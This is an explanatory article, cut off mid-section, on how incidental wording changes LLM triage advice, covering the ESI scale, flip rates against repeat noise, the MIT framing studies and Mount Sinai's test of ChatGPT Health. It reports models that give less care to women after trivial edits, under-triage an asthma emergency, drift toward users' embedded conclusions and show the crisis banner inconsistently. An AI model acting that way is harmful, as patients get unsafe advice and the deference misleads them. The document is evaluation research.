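# When incidental wording changes AI triage advice: evidence, rules and remedies

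## What does it mean for triage advice to depend on framing?

Triage is the sorting of people or cases by urgency or need when there are too few staff, beds or hours to serve everyone at once. Emergency nurses triage patients, ambulance call-takers triage calls, housing officers triage applicants for flats, and moderators triage reported posts. Some organisations that do this work now take advice from a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text. The model receives a description of a case in ordinary language and writes or selects an answer. Its advice may shift when someone describes the same case differently, for example in a more worried tone, in another order, or with a label such as "frequent attender" in the first line. Incidental framing means the features of a description that should not affect the case's priority. A model's framing sensitivity is the degree to which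 its advice changes when only those features change.

### Levels and queues

Triage can work as classification or as ranking. Classification gives each case a level on a fixed scale without regard to the other cases, so ten people can all be urgent. Ranking puts people in order, so moving one person up moves someone else down. Many services do both, sorting cases into levels and then ranking the people within each level.

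A slightly more alarming message changes a person's triage level only if the case was already near the boundary between two levels. In a queue, the same change matters wherever two people are ranked close together, and the person who loses a place may have written nothing unusual. A model that must put one of two people first will do so even when the facts give no reason to, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of LLMs that grade answers, treats such forced choices as magnifying differences that do not exist. Whole rankings need their own measures of consistency, such as the share of pairs of people whose order changes.

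Triage errors do different harm depending on their direction. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than the reference judgment, so the patient waits while the condition worsens. Over-triage means rating it as more urgent, which mostly harms other people, because a bed, a scan or an ambulance goes to someone who could have waited. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each adviser, human or machine, separately for harm and for "overburden", its word for unnecessary escalation. How much weight each error deserves depends on the setting. A children's emergency department may accept many false alarms to avoid one missed case of sepsis, whereas a housing office that wrongly moves one family up the list also wrongly moves another down. So a framing effect that raises the urgency ratings of worried writers is a different problem from one that lowers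 them, even if both change the same number of recommendations.

### From a written case to a level

Most emergency departments in the United States classify patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the current version as four questions that a nurse answers in order.

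- Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If so, the level is 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or lethargic, or is there severe pain or distress? Any of these can justify level 2.
- How many kinds of resources (laboratory tests, scans, intravenous drugs) will the visit take? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
- Are the vital signs worrying? An adult with a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or blood oxygen below 92% may belong in a more urgent level after all.

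Unlike the Manchester and Australasian scales, ESI attaches no time limit to a level. Its numbers are also only ranks. Moving from 3 to 2 means a patient is at risk of deteriorating, while moving from 5 to 4 means a patient is expected to need one test. The Emergency Nurses Association therefore warns against averaging levels. If a new wording moves the average by a tenth, we still can't tell which patients changed level.

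Someone has to describe a patient in text before an LLM can assign a triage level. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used a fixed template with slots for name, age and gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The prompt told the model to act as an experienced triage nurse and give a level from 1 to 5 with a brief justification. An LLM generates its reply one piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one. When the reply reaches the level, "2" might have a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4, so the same patient can get different levels on different runs.

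A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each piece of text. At zero, it always picks the most likely piece. Even then, a hosted service can give different answers to the same prompt. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues explain in *Instability Floors* (2026) that the software rounds numbers when it calculates the probabilities, and the rounding depends on which other requests the machine is processing in the same batch.

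The template leaves out much of what a nurse would learn in person, such as the patient's general appearance, effort of breathing, ability to walk and the ambulance crew's account. Young and Matthews therefore describe their task as assigning levels from text and say that it is not triage. The missing information matters for framing because a nurse can compare a frightened-sounding description with how calm the patient looks, while the model has only the description and any measurements supplied with it.

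### Who does the framing

The person seeking help gives the earliest account and chooses what to mention first, how much to apologise and how much fear to show. Gourabathina and colleagues imitate variation in this account with two kinds of rewrite, one more emotional or colloquial and one full of hedges and anxious language.

A professional then writes the record and frames the case again, for example by choosing between "reports pain" and "claims to be in pain" for the same patient. The Emergency Nurses Association cautions nurses about this kind of cue, noting that people whom staff describe as "difficult" and people with a history of mental illness or substance use are especially exposed to biased triage. Such a remark can stay in a file long after the visit that prompted it, and it becomes part of the input to any LLM given that file.

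The organisation that runs the system writes the model's instructions, which the patient never sees. Young and Matthews compare four versions of these instructions. The first simply asks for a triage level, the second adds step-by-step reasoning, the third tells the model to use only signs of clinical severity, and the fourth removes name, age and gender from the case. The fourth changes more than the framing, because age affects medical risk. Young and Matthews also include a separate condition that keeps age in. Organisations also decide how to state odds, and can describe the same odds as a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of missing it.

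If the advice shifts, a tester needs to know whose words changed, because the remedy depends on who wrote them. A frightened caller can't be expected to use neutral wording, but a hospital can train its staff to leave out loaded remarks. It can also rewrite an instruction to the AI in an afternoon, though a badly worded instruction affects every case.

### When tone is evidence

Suppose a clinic receives two messages. One reads, "Tight chest since seven this morning, worse on the stairs." The other reads, "Sorry to bother anyone, I'm really frightened and probably being silly, but my chest has been tight since seven this morning and it's worse on the stairs." Both give the same symptom, timing and trigger, which leaves the question of whether the fear in the second message is incidental.

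Under the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a patient's distress may not be incidental, because severe physical or psychological distress can put a patient in level 2. Worry can also carry information about the illness itself. At Monash Health, an Australian health service, staff asked the adults accompanying sick children whether they were worried that the child was getting worse, and recorded the answer alongside the vital signs. According to the researchers' account in InSight+ (2025), staff asked before every set of vital signs taken after triage. Children whose caregivers said yes went to intensive care more often (6.9% against 1.8%), and the link was stronger than for any abnormal vital sign. *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar link for adults' worry about themselves.

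These findings, however, come from asking people directly how worried they were, and how worried a person sounds can differ from how worried they are. In *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline*, high self-rated worry was associated with longer hospital stays, but parents with a foreign accent, who often rated their worry high, were often interrupted or got no response to their worry. A model that judges fear by how fluent and dramatic the writing is could repeat that mistake.

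Wording can be treated as incidental when it gives a competent judge no relevant information beyond what the rest of the case contains. "He is much worse than an hour ago" is not incidental, even in a breathless message, because it reports a change over time. Three exclamation marks after it probably are. A careful test keeps the report of deterioration in both versions and varies only the punctuation and the apologies. When it is unclear whether a difference is incidental, testers can check whether physicians' own recommendations stay the same across the two versions. Testers should also change a fact that ought to affect the advice, because a model that ignored every change in the text would pass the first test but be useless for triage.

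### Flips and repeat noise

Two versions of one case that differ in a single controlled detail form a minimal pair. With a set of such pairs, a tester can compute the flip rate:

flip rate = pairs whose two recommendations differ ÷ all pairs

Testers choose what counts as a different answer, and their choice affects how often advice appears to depend on framing. Young and Matthews count any change of ESI level. Bellibatlu and colleagues first reduce the scale to yes or no, with levels 1 and 2 as high acuity, so a move from level 4 to level 5 doesn't count. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, allow the answers yes, no and uncertain. They count all changes of category and, separately, only reversals between yes and no. Counting changed answers misses some shifts in probability. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models choose between two people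 who need medical care, and a choice counts as flipped only if the probability of choosing one of them crosses one half. A wording that raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't affect the flip rate, which is one reason the paper's main measure is the average shift in probability.

The larger difficulty is that a model may disagree with itself. Repeat noise is the share of disagreements when exactly the same input goes in again. For a yes-or-no recommendation, let p be the chance that the model rates a given case urgent. Two independent runs disagree if one comes out urgent and the other does not, which can happen in either order:

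repeat noise = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is zero for a case where the model always gives the same answer, and it peaks at one half when p = 0.5. To estimate it, a tester runs the case R times and compares every pair of runs. If k runs are classified as urgent, then k(R − k) of the R(R − 1)/2 pairs disagree. Ten runs give 45 pairs per case.

Now change the wording, and let q be the chance of an urgent rating under the new version. With one run of each, the expected flip rate is

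p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the right-hand side, which is the average repeat noise of the two wordings plus the square of the wording's effect. If the wording has no effect, the flip rate equals the repeat noise, which can be large. A modest effect adds little to the flip rate because it is squared. For example, a shift of 0.1 in the chance of an urgent rating adds only 0.01.

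### A worked example

Suppose a hospital writes 100 invented cases, each in a plain wording and an anxious wording, and asks a model only whether each case is urgent. Under both wordings, the model always rates 40 cases urgent and never rates another 40 urgent. The other 20 cases are borderline, with a 0.5 chance of an urgent rating in the plain wording and 0.8 in the anxious one. A panel of doctors has decided that the model is right on all 80 steady cases and that 10 of the 20 borderline cases are urgent. The hospital repeats every version many times, and the table gives the averages for one pass through the 100 cases.

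| | Plain wording | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 50 | 56 |
| Repeat noise | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Correct | 90 | 90 |
| Under-triage | 5 | 2 |
| Over-triage | 5 | 8 |

Only the borderline cases produce any disagreement. Between the two wordings, 20 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 10 recommendations flip, a flip rate of 10%. The proper baseline is the average noise of the two wordings, 8.2%, so the excess is 1.8 points. That excess comes from a 30-point rise in the chance of an urgent rating for a fifth of the patients. Without the proper baseline, a tester could attribute the whole 10% to tone, or conclude that tone has no effect because rerunning the plain wording also flips 10% of recommendations.

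The direction of the flips shows the effect far more clearly. Of the 10 flips, 8 go from not urgent to urgent and 2 go the other way. If tone had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, the exact McNemar test gives about an 11% probability of a split at least this lopsided, which is too high to rule out chance. With 250 cases of the same mix, the hospital could expect 25 flips, split 20 to 5, and the probability would fall to about 0.4%. The test can't detect a wording that raises the urgency for some patients and lowers it for as many others, because those changes cancel out in the total. Only repeated runs of each case will reveal them.

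Measuring the noise is better than relying on a fixed cut-off. Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance, but in the invented hospital repeat noise alone would exceed 5%. They also ran 500 cases twice through Gemini-3-Flash, which is a better check but covers only one of their models on one hosting service. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running both wordings repeatedly in random order, reporting a separate figure for each kind of decision, and using the same settings as the live system. The settings matter because if a model always gives its most likely answer, even a small shift in probability past one half, say from 0.45 to 0.55, flips the answer every time.

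### Accuracy and consistency

In the table, accuracy is 90% under both wordings, but 10 patients in each pass get a different recommendation. Under-triage falls from 5 to 2 while over-triage rises from 5 to 8. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with that of a wasted bed, which accuracy doesn't measure. A hospital that checked only accuracy would conclude that tone made no difference. Accuracy compares answers with a reference, so gains for some patients can offset losses for others. Checking consistency means comparing the answers with each other, which counts every changed recommendation, or flip. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which concerns technical shortcuts in running LLMs, describes a release check that requires a shortcut to pass separate tests for the change in accuracy and for flips beyond repeat noise.

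Zhang and colleagues point out that stable advice can still be inappropriate, and that some variation is reasonable when a case doesn't say what the person wants. A model that put every patient in level 3 would have a flip rate of zero and repeat noise of zero, even though it would send people in cardiac arrest to the waiting room. Testers therefore need a reference judgment as well as a flip rate. In emergency care, that reference is often the level a nurse assigned at the time, after hearing the case described in one particular way.

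## How much does a patient's way of writing change the advice?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran three linked tests in which models, and later medical students and physicians, judged the same cases worded differently. In the earliest test, rewriting patients' messages led models to advise less care. In the latest, from September 2026, the models advised more care than physicians thought necessary, and rewriting often widened the gap. The two results appear to conflict, and both need some qualification.

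### Typing errors, stray spaces and "colorful" language

For the first test, in *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used 61 invented questions from cancer patients, each with a short medical summary, and 147 health questions from the online forum Reddit. They left out conditions in which the patient's sex could matter medically. They made nine altered versions of each message. Five came from simple rules: all capitals, all lower case, exclamation marks for full stops, typing errors in 3% of characters, and stray spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote the other four, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound unsure or added "colorful" language. In one colourful version, a patient's plain report of a rash began with "Oh god" and ended in an exclamation mark.

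Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised in medicine. They wrote open-ended replies in the role of a primary care physician or an oncologist. Llama-3-8B then read each reply and recorded three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get a test, referral or other resource. The researchers submitted each message three times so they could subtract the variation between repeated runs.

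Above that noise, advice about managing at home changed in a further 7.3% of cases on average, and in 12.9% after a colourful rewrite. Advice about visits and advice about tests each changed in roughly a further 3%. The university's announcement, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, describes a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage, but in the paper that figure includes changes in both directions. Changes toward self-management alone were 4.6 points above noise, and about 4 points were errors when judged against clinicians' own answers.

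Even 4.6 points overstates the net shift toward less care, because advice for other patients moved toward more care. If shifts in both directions are given as shares of all cases, the net change is a rise of zero to two points in advice to self-manage and a fall of four to five points in advice to visit. These are ranges because the paper's printed averages don't quite match the means of its nine rows. Overall accuracy did not change. Gourabathina and colleagues present the result as brittleness and do not claim that any particular rewrite reliably shifts advice in one direction.

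Under most alterations to the text, the models were more likely to stop recommending a visit for women than for men, including visits that clinicians thought necessary. Stray spaces alone produced about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice about self-management changed more often for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay at home.

In a supplementary experiment at temperature zero, the researchers assumed that repeating the same message would not change the recommendation, and they reported that rewriting flipped 24% of recommendations. Their table for those runs also gives 24% for the unaltered messages, so it is unclear how much the rewriting added.

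### Would people have reacted the same way?

A model's advice may shift because the rewrite changed something that a clinician would also notice. To test this, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (*The MedPerturb Dataset*, 2025) gave 800 case descriptions to 36 medical students and to four models, again including GPT-4. This time the models answered the three questions directly with yes or no. The models almost never advised managing at home, while the students advised it about 37 percentage points more often.

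The paper concludes that gender and tone affect models more than people. Its evidence is mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. High values are supposed to indicate stability, but the measure is also low whenever an adviser gives nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose a model recommends self-care for the same 2 patients in 100 whatever the wording. It scores only 0.14 bits, even though its advice never changes. Students who recommend self-care for half the patients, and reverse a fifth of their answers in each direction after a rewrite, score 0.28 bits. The models in this test also gave nearly everyone the same answer, so their low scores don't establish that tone affected them more.

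In another kind of rewrite, GPT-4 turned a case into a simulated consultation and then summarised it. Students who read these summaries recommended self-management over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often, while the models' average advice barely changed. The summaries may have dropped or softened clinical details, which would make the students' reaction reasonable. No student saw two versions of the same case, and students agreed with each other only modestly, so some of the apparent change also reflects disagreement between them. Still, a hospital that gives its staff AI-written summaries can't assume that framing affects only the model's advice.

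### *Sense and Sensitivity*

The 2026 study replaced the students with ten physicians who had an average of 12 years' experience. Gourabathina and colleagues built 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases and collected 226,191 model responses. Three physicians read each of 2,454 scenarios, producing 7,356 annotations. The study used their majority answer on the unaltered case as the reference for the same three decisions as before, which were whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral.

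GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its instructions called for much milder changes than in 2025. It could add one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence, but could not use capitals or words like "urgent". In one example, arms that "sometimes hurt" became arms that "really sometimes hurt". The tone changes applied only to the forum posts and the cancer patients' messages, because the other cases were not in patients' own words. The gender changes also applied to exam questions and structured cases that test clinical reasoning.

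On unaltered cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. Both scores look better than they are. Always giving the more common answer would score about 84 to 85%, because most patients in the set needed care. Each physician was also compared with a majority that included their own vote, and GPT-4o's answer was the majority of three runs.

GPT-4o lost 10.11 points when the patient's tone was colourful, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, lost 15.91. MedGemma-27B, Google's open medical model, never lost more than 3.62, but it started from 74.2%. Llama-3.3-70B also looked fairly steady on some measures, partly because it recommended care to nearly everyone. The model that gave the best advice on clean text was not the steadiest, and some of the steadiness reflected consistently poor advice.

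Tone was tested on harder material than the full set, so a fair comparison must use a single source. The table gives average accuracy over the three decisions for the forum posts alone.

| Forum posts, accuracy (%) | Unaltered | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
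| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 64.2 | 67.9 |

GPT-4o's ten-point loss remains in this comparison, but the physicians also lost three to five points on every rewrite. Part of the physicians' loss probably comes from the scoring, because their votes count toward the reference answer only when they read the original case.

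The table also suggests that tone didn't cause all of the losses. Qwen lost 12 to 14 points under every rewrite, including those meant to change only the patient's gender. DeepSeek lost more when the gender changed than when the tone did. Even GPT-4o lost 5.4 points when the gender was swapped, over half of what it lost with colourful language. Either these models are sensitive to almost any edit, or the rewrites had something else in common, such as small changes that GPT-4o made without being told to when it rewrote the messages. A control in which GPT-4o retyped each message unchanged would help to separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

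### Do physicians' answers show that wording is incidental?

Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. The next table shows how accuracy changed on these cases, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Physicians | GPT-4o | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek | MedGemma |
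|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | +0.5 | −2.2 | −4.6 | −6.9 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Visit | +0.5 | −6.0 | −2.5 | −16.3 | −22.5 | −0.2 |
| Test or referral | +1.4 | −2.6 | −3.4 | −15.6 | −19.5 | +0.1 |
| Overall | +0.8 | −3.6 | −3.5 | −13.0 | −14.2 | −1.3 |

(The paper's summary table prints −12.5 for DeepSeek on visits. Its detailed results give −22.5, which also fits the overall figure.)

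The way cases were selected left little room for the scores in the physicians' column to change. The reference answer is the physicians' majority on the unaltered case, and a case is kept only if their majority on the rewrite is the same. In every remaining case, at least two of the three physicians match the reference on both versions, so only a lone dissenter can move the score. The selection puts no such limit on the models' scores. If the researchers had kept only the cases where GPT-4o's answer stayed the same, GPT-4o would have shown no loss, and any losses would have been the physicians'.

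The discarded cases are better evidence about the physicians, whose majority view changed in roughly 9 to 27% of cases, depending on the decision and the rewrite. Some of this change is ordinary disagreement, because different physicians read the two versions. To measure how much wording affects physicians, a study would need one panel to select the stable cases and another to be scored on them. It would also need a third set of readings, of the unaltered text, to measure how much physicians' answers vary when the wording stays the same.

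None of this explains away the models' losses. Researchers did not choose the cases by looking at the models' answers, and they compared each model with its own accuracy on the same cases. Random variation between repeats alone wouldn't lower the average either, since it affects the unaltered versions too. On the retained cases, GPT-4o lost about 5.4 points under each of the two tone rewrites, roughly half its loss under colourful tone before the selection. The table is therefore fair evidence that models lose accuracy on rewritten cases whose answer physicians agree about, but poor evidence that rewriting doesn't affect physicians' accuracy.

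Even with a better panel, physician agreement is a limited test of whether wording is incidental. A yes-or-no answer can miss clinical differences. In one message a cancer patient had "difficulty swallowing", which GPT-4o's uncertain version changed to "some difficulty swallowing". The physicians recommended a visit either way, but a nurse deciding between today and next week might reasonably treat the two differently. The test can also exclude rewrites that changed only the tone. If an anxious tone leads physicians to take a patient less seriously, their answer changes, and the case is dropped as though the clinical content had changed. The results would then miss a bias that doctors and models share. Asking physicians to read both versions side by side and mark any difference in clinical content would be a more direct check, although readers who see both may judge more consistently than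 they do at work.

The five models are also old, released between 2024 and mid-2025, and the two earlier MIT studies used even older ones. Newer models may be less affected by wording, but these results give no reason to assume so from higher accuracy alone.

### Less care or more?

The 2025 and 2026 studies use different baselines. *The Medium is the Message* compares a model's advice with the same model's advice on the unaltered message. It separately counts changes toward less care, which its authors consider more dangerous, but not changes toward more care. *Sense and Sensitivity* compares models with physicians and scores unnecessary escalation alongside harm. Both findings can be true, because a model can recommend too many visits overall and still stop recommending a necessary one when a patient sounds unsure.

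In two examples from the 2026 study, an uncertain tone changed the advice in opposite directions. When a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch hedged a little more, all five models switched to recommending a test or referral that the physicians considered unnecessary. When the cancer patient with trouble swallowing did the same, four of the five models stopped recommending the visit and the tests, which the physicians wanted for both versions of the message.

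The format of the question probably contributes too. In the first study, models wrote open replies, which could include conditional advice such as resting and coming back if the pain gets worse, and a second model had to reduce each reply to yes or no. In the later studies, the models had to give a definite answer, and most tended to recommend care. The models, the strength of the rewrites and the scoring also changed between studies, so nobody can say how much of the difference in results comes from each. Running both designs on one set of current models would settle this. Until someone does, a service can't assume that anxious or untidy writing will push advice in a known direction, and it can't correct for the effect simply by making the model more cautious.

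### Questions that contain their own answer

Patients often put a conclusion into the question, such as "This is just a side effect, right?" They may also repeat someone else's view, such as a relative's claim that the symptoms are minor. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy drops when a prompt states an outside opinion assertively, and recommends hedged language instead. That advice suits a clinician quoting a colleague, but it is hard to reconcile with the MIT result that accuracy also drops when patients' own symptoms are described in hedged language.

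*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine open models answer correctly when questions about the same case are worded differently. The medical part uses 100 difficult cases from journals, each with about 60 yes-or-no questions. Some questions name the right diagnosis and others a wrong one, in both plain and negated forms ("Is this A?" and "This is not A, correct?"), so a model gains nothing by always agreeing with the user. Across medicine and the other fields in the benchmark, models with strong average accuracy scored close to zero when a case counted only if they answered every version correctly.

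Requiring correct answers to all 60 questions about a case is a severe standard. A model that got 95% of the questions right, with its errors scattered at random, would meet it in only about 5% of cases. The near-zero score means that few cases are answered correctly under every phrasing, but a patient usually asks in one or two ways, so average accuracy is more relevant to that patient.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, give a better idea of the size of the effect. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked opposite questions about the same evidence, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed. When a model was asked the positive question twice, its two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative,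 they agreed 72.0% of the time. Opposite framing therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement to the nearly 24 points found when the same question was repeated. The researchers repeated only the positive question, so if answers to negative questions vary more on repetition, the true effect of framing is smaller.

In longer conversations the gap grew to almost eight points. The simulated patient first asked about the treatment, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then asked for confirmation ("that's safe right?") and finally thanked the model for its supposed recommendation. In most models the effect increased as the conversation went on, though apparently not in GPT-5.1. Using plain rather than technical language made no measurable difference, perhaps because every model received the same trial summaries.

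These questions are about whether a treatment works, not how urgently someone needs care. But the test includes GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025 and newer than any model in the MIT studies. Agreement fell in all eight models when the question was reversed.

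## What did the tests of ChatGPT Health show, and were they fair?

The MIT researchers tested models on their own, whereas ChatGPT Health is a finished product that gives the public advice, including how urgently to see a clinician. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026, and researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies and that remarks from friends or family could change its advice. However, the 52% comes from only two illnesses, and the effect of the remarks is smaller and less one-sided than the paper's abstract suggests.

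### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

The researchers created 60 cases by writing 30 clinical scenarios from 21 fields of medicine in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians used published guidelines to place each case on a four-level scale. Level A means the patient can monitor the problem at home, B means an appointment within weeks, C means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D means going to the emergency department immediately. Half the cases had a single correct level. The other half were what the paper calls edge cases, for which the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

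The test then varied four details of each case.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | No remark | Someone else's false reassurance ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or false alarm |
| Access barrier | None | A problem with insurance, transport or work |
| Race | Not stated, counted as white | "Black" |
| Sex | Man | Woman |

A factorial design tests every combination of settings. Here, four factors with two settings each gave 16 combinations, so the 60 cases produced 960 prompts. Every response helps measure all four factors because the settings are balanced. For example, the prompts with a remark and those without one include equal numbers of men and women. However, the researchers ran each prompt only once, so they could not directly measure how much the responses vary when the same prompt is repeated.

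Each prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its view briefly, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

### Where the 52% comes from

The next table covers the 30 cases with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Cases | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
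|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B, within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C, within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D, emergency | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The supplement that Ramaswamy and colleagues published with the paper shows that ChatGPT Health triaged 35% of nonurgent presentations and 48% of emergency conditions correctly, so its error rates were 65% and 52%. The abstract places the worst failures at "nonurgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)", and some readers have taken these figures for error rates. A summary for clinicians from epocrates, *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), presents them that way.

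The four emergency cases describe an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Several replies acknowledged that the attack was persisting but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

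In the published reviewer reports on the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one referee questioned whether so few emergency cases could support such a prominent claim. The researchers then tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses, 33 of which missed the emergency, lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies among its users, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose. The same referee pointed out that 960 prompts aren't 960 separate tests if the variations barely affect the answers. The asthma result is still worrying, because the error recurred in nearly every version of the case.

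In cases that needed only home care, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 95% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, and in 34% when it also had findings. A finding such as a negative throat swab is good evidence that a sore throat can wait, so that difference isn't a framing effect.

### What remarks from friends and family changed

The framing result concerns the 30 edge cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared each response with the answer to the plain version of the same case, which describes a man and mentions no race, remark or barrier. They counted a response as a shift if its triage level differed from that answer. Shifts occurred in 8 of 240 responses to prompts without a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%), so adding a remark changed the advice about ten more times in every hundred borderline prompts. The prompts without a remark include the 30 plain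 versions, which can't differ from themselves. Excluding them raises the 3.3% rate to 3.8%.

The published odds ratio of 11.7 makes the effect sound much larger. The odds of a shift are the number of responses that shifted divided by the number that didn't. They were 8/232 without a remark and 32/208 with one, which gives a pooled odds ratio of about 4.5. The 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same case. Such a model gives a higher ratio than the pooled figures when some cases shift easily and others hardly ever do. The 11.7 estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

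The odds ratio also covers shifts in either direction. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more. The abstract mentions only friends and family who played symptoms down, but the remarks also included false alarms. The published figures combine the two, so they can't show how far reassurance alone lowers urgency. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted, so most of these patients received different but still defensible advice.

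The researchers tested each factor's effect on under-triage in clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, and on shifts in edge cases.

| Factor | Under-triage in clear cases, without → with | Shifts in edge cases, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | 17.9% → 13.4% | 3.3% → 13.3% |
| Access barrier | 17.0% → 14.3% | 7.1% → 9.6% |
| Black patient | 14.3% → 17.0% | 9.6% → 7.1% |
| Woman | 14.3% → 17.0% | 7.5% → 9.2% |

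Only the effect of remarks on edge cases was statistically significant. In their reply to the referees, the researchers suggest that a remark has little influence on the answer when clinical signs are strong, which would explain why clear cases didn't show the same effect.

The results for race, sex and access barriers are weak evidence of equal treatment. They are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight without, but chance could easily produce that gap in so few responses.

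### Inconsistent crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner that links to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers tested it on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. They ran each scenario with and without medical findings, in the usual 16 versions, and the banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses.

In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also listed normal laboratory results. Normal results are no reason to withhold a helpline number, so this is close to a pure framing effect. The effect was reversed in another scenario, where the patient had no method in mind. There the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message included findings and in 7 of 16 when it didn't. Four of the seven scenarios never produced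 the banner.

The test showed that the alert banner was unreliable, including for some patients at high risk. In Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for that is thin. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when they had a method in mind and 23 of 96 when they did not, and a single scenario in each group accounted for every banner.

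### Did the forced letter cause the missed emergencies?

Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse. Before publication, a referee had made a similar objection and suggested letting the product answer freely. The researchers kept the letter answers to make scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that open-ended advice might be more hedged.

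Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the objection in two experiments (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they work, so they used other models directly.

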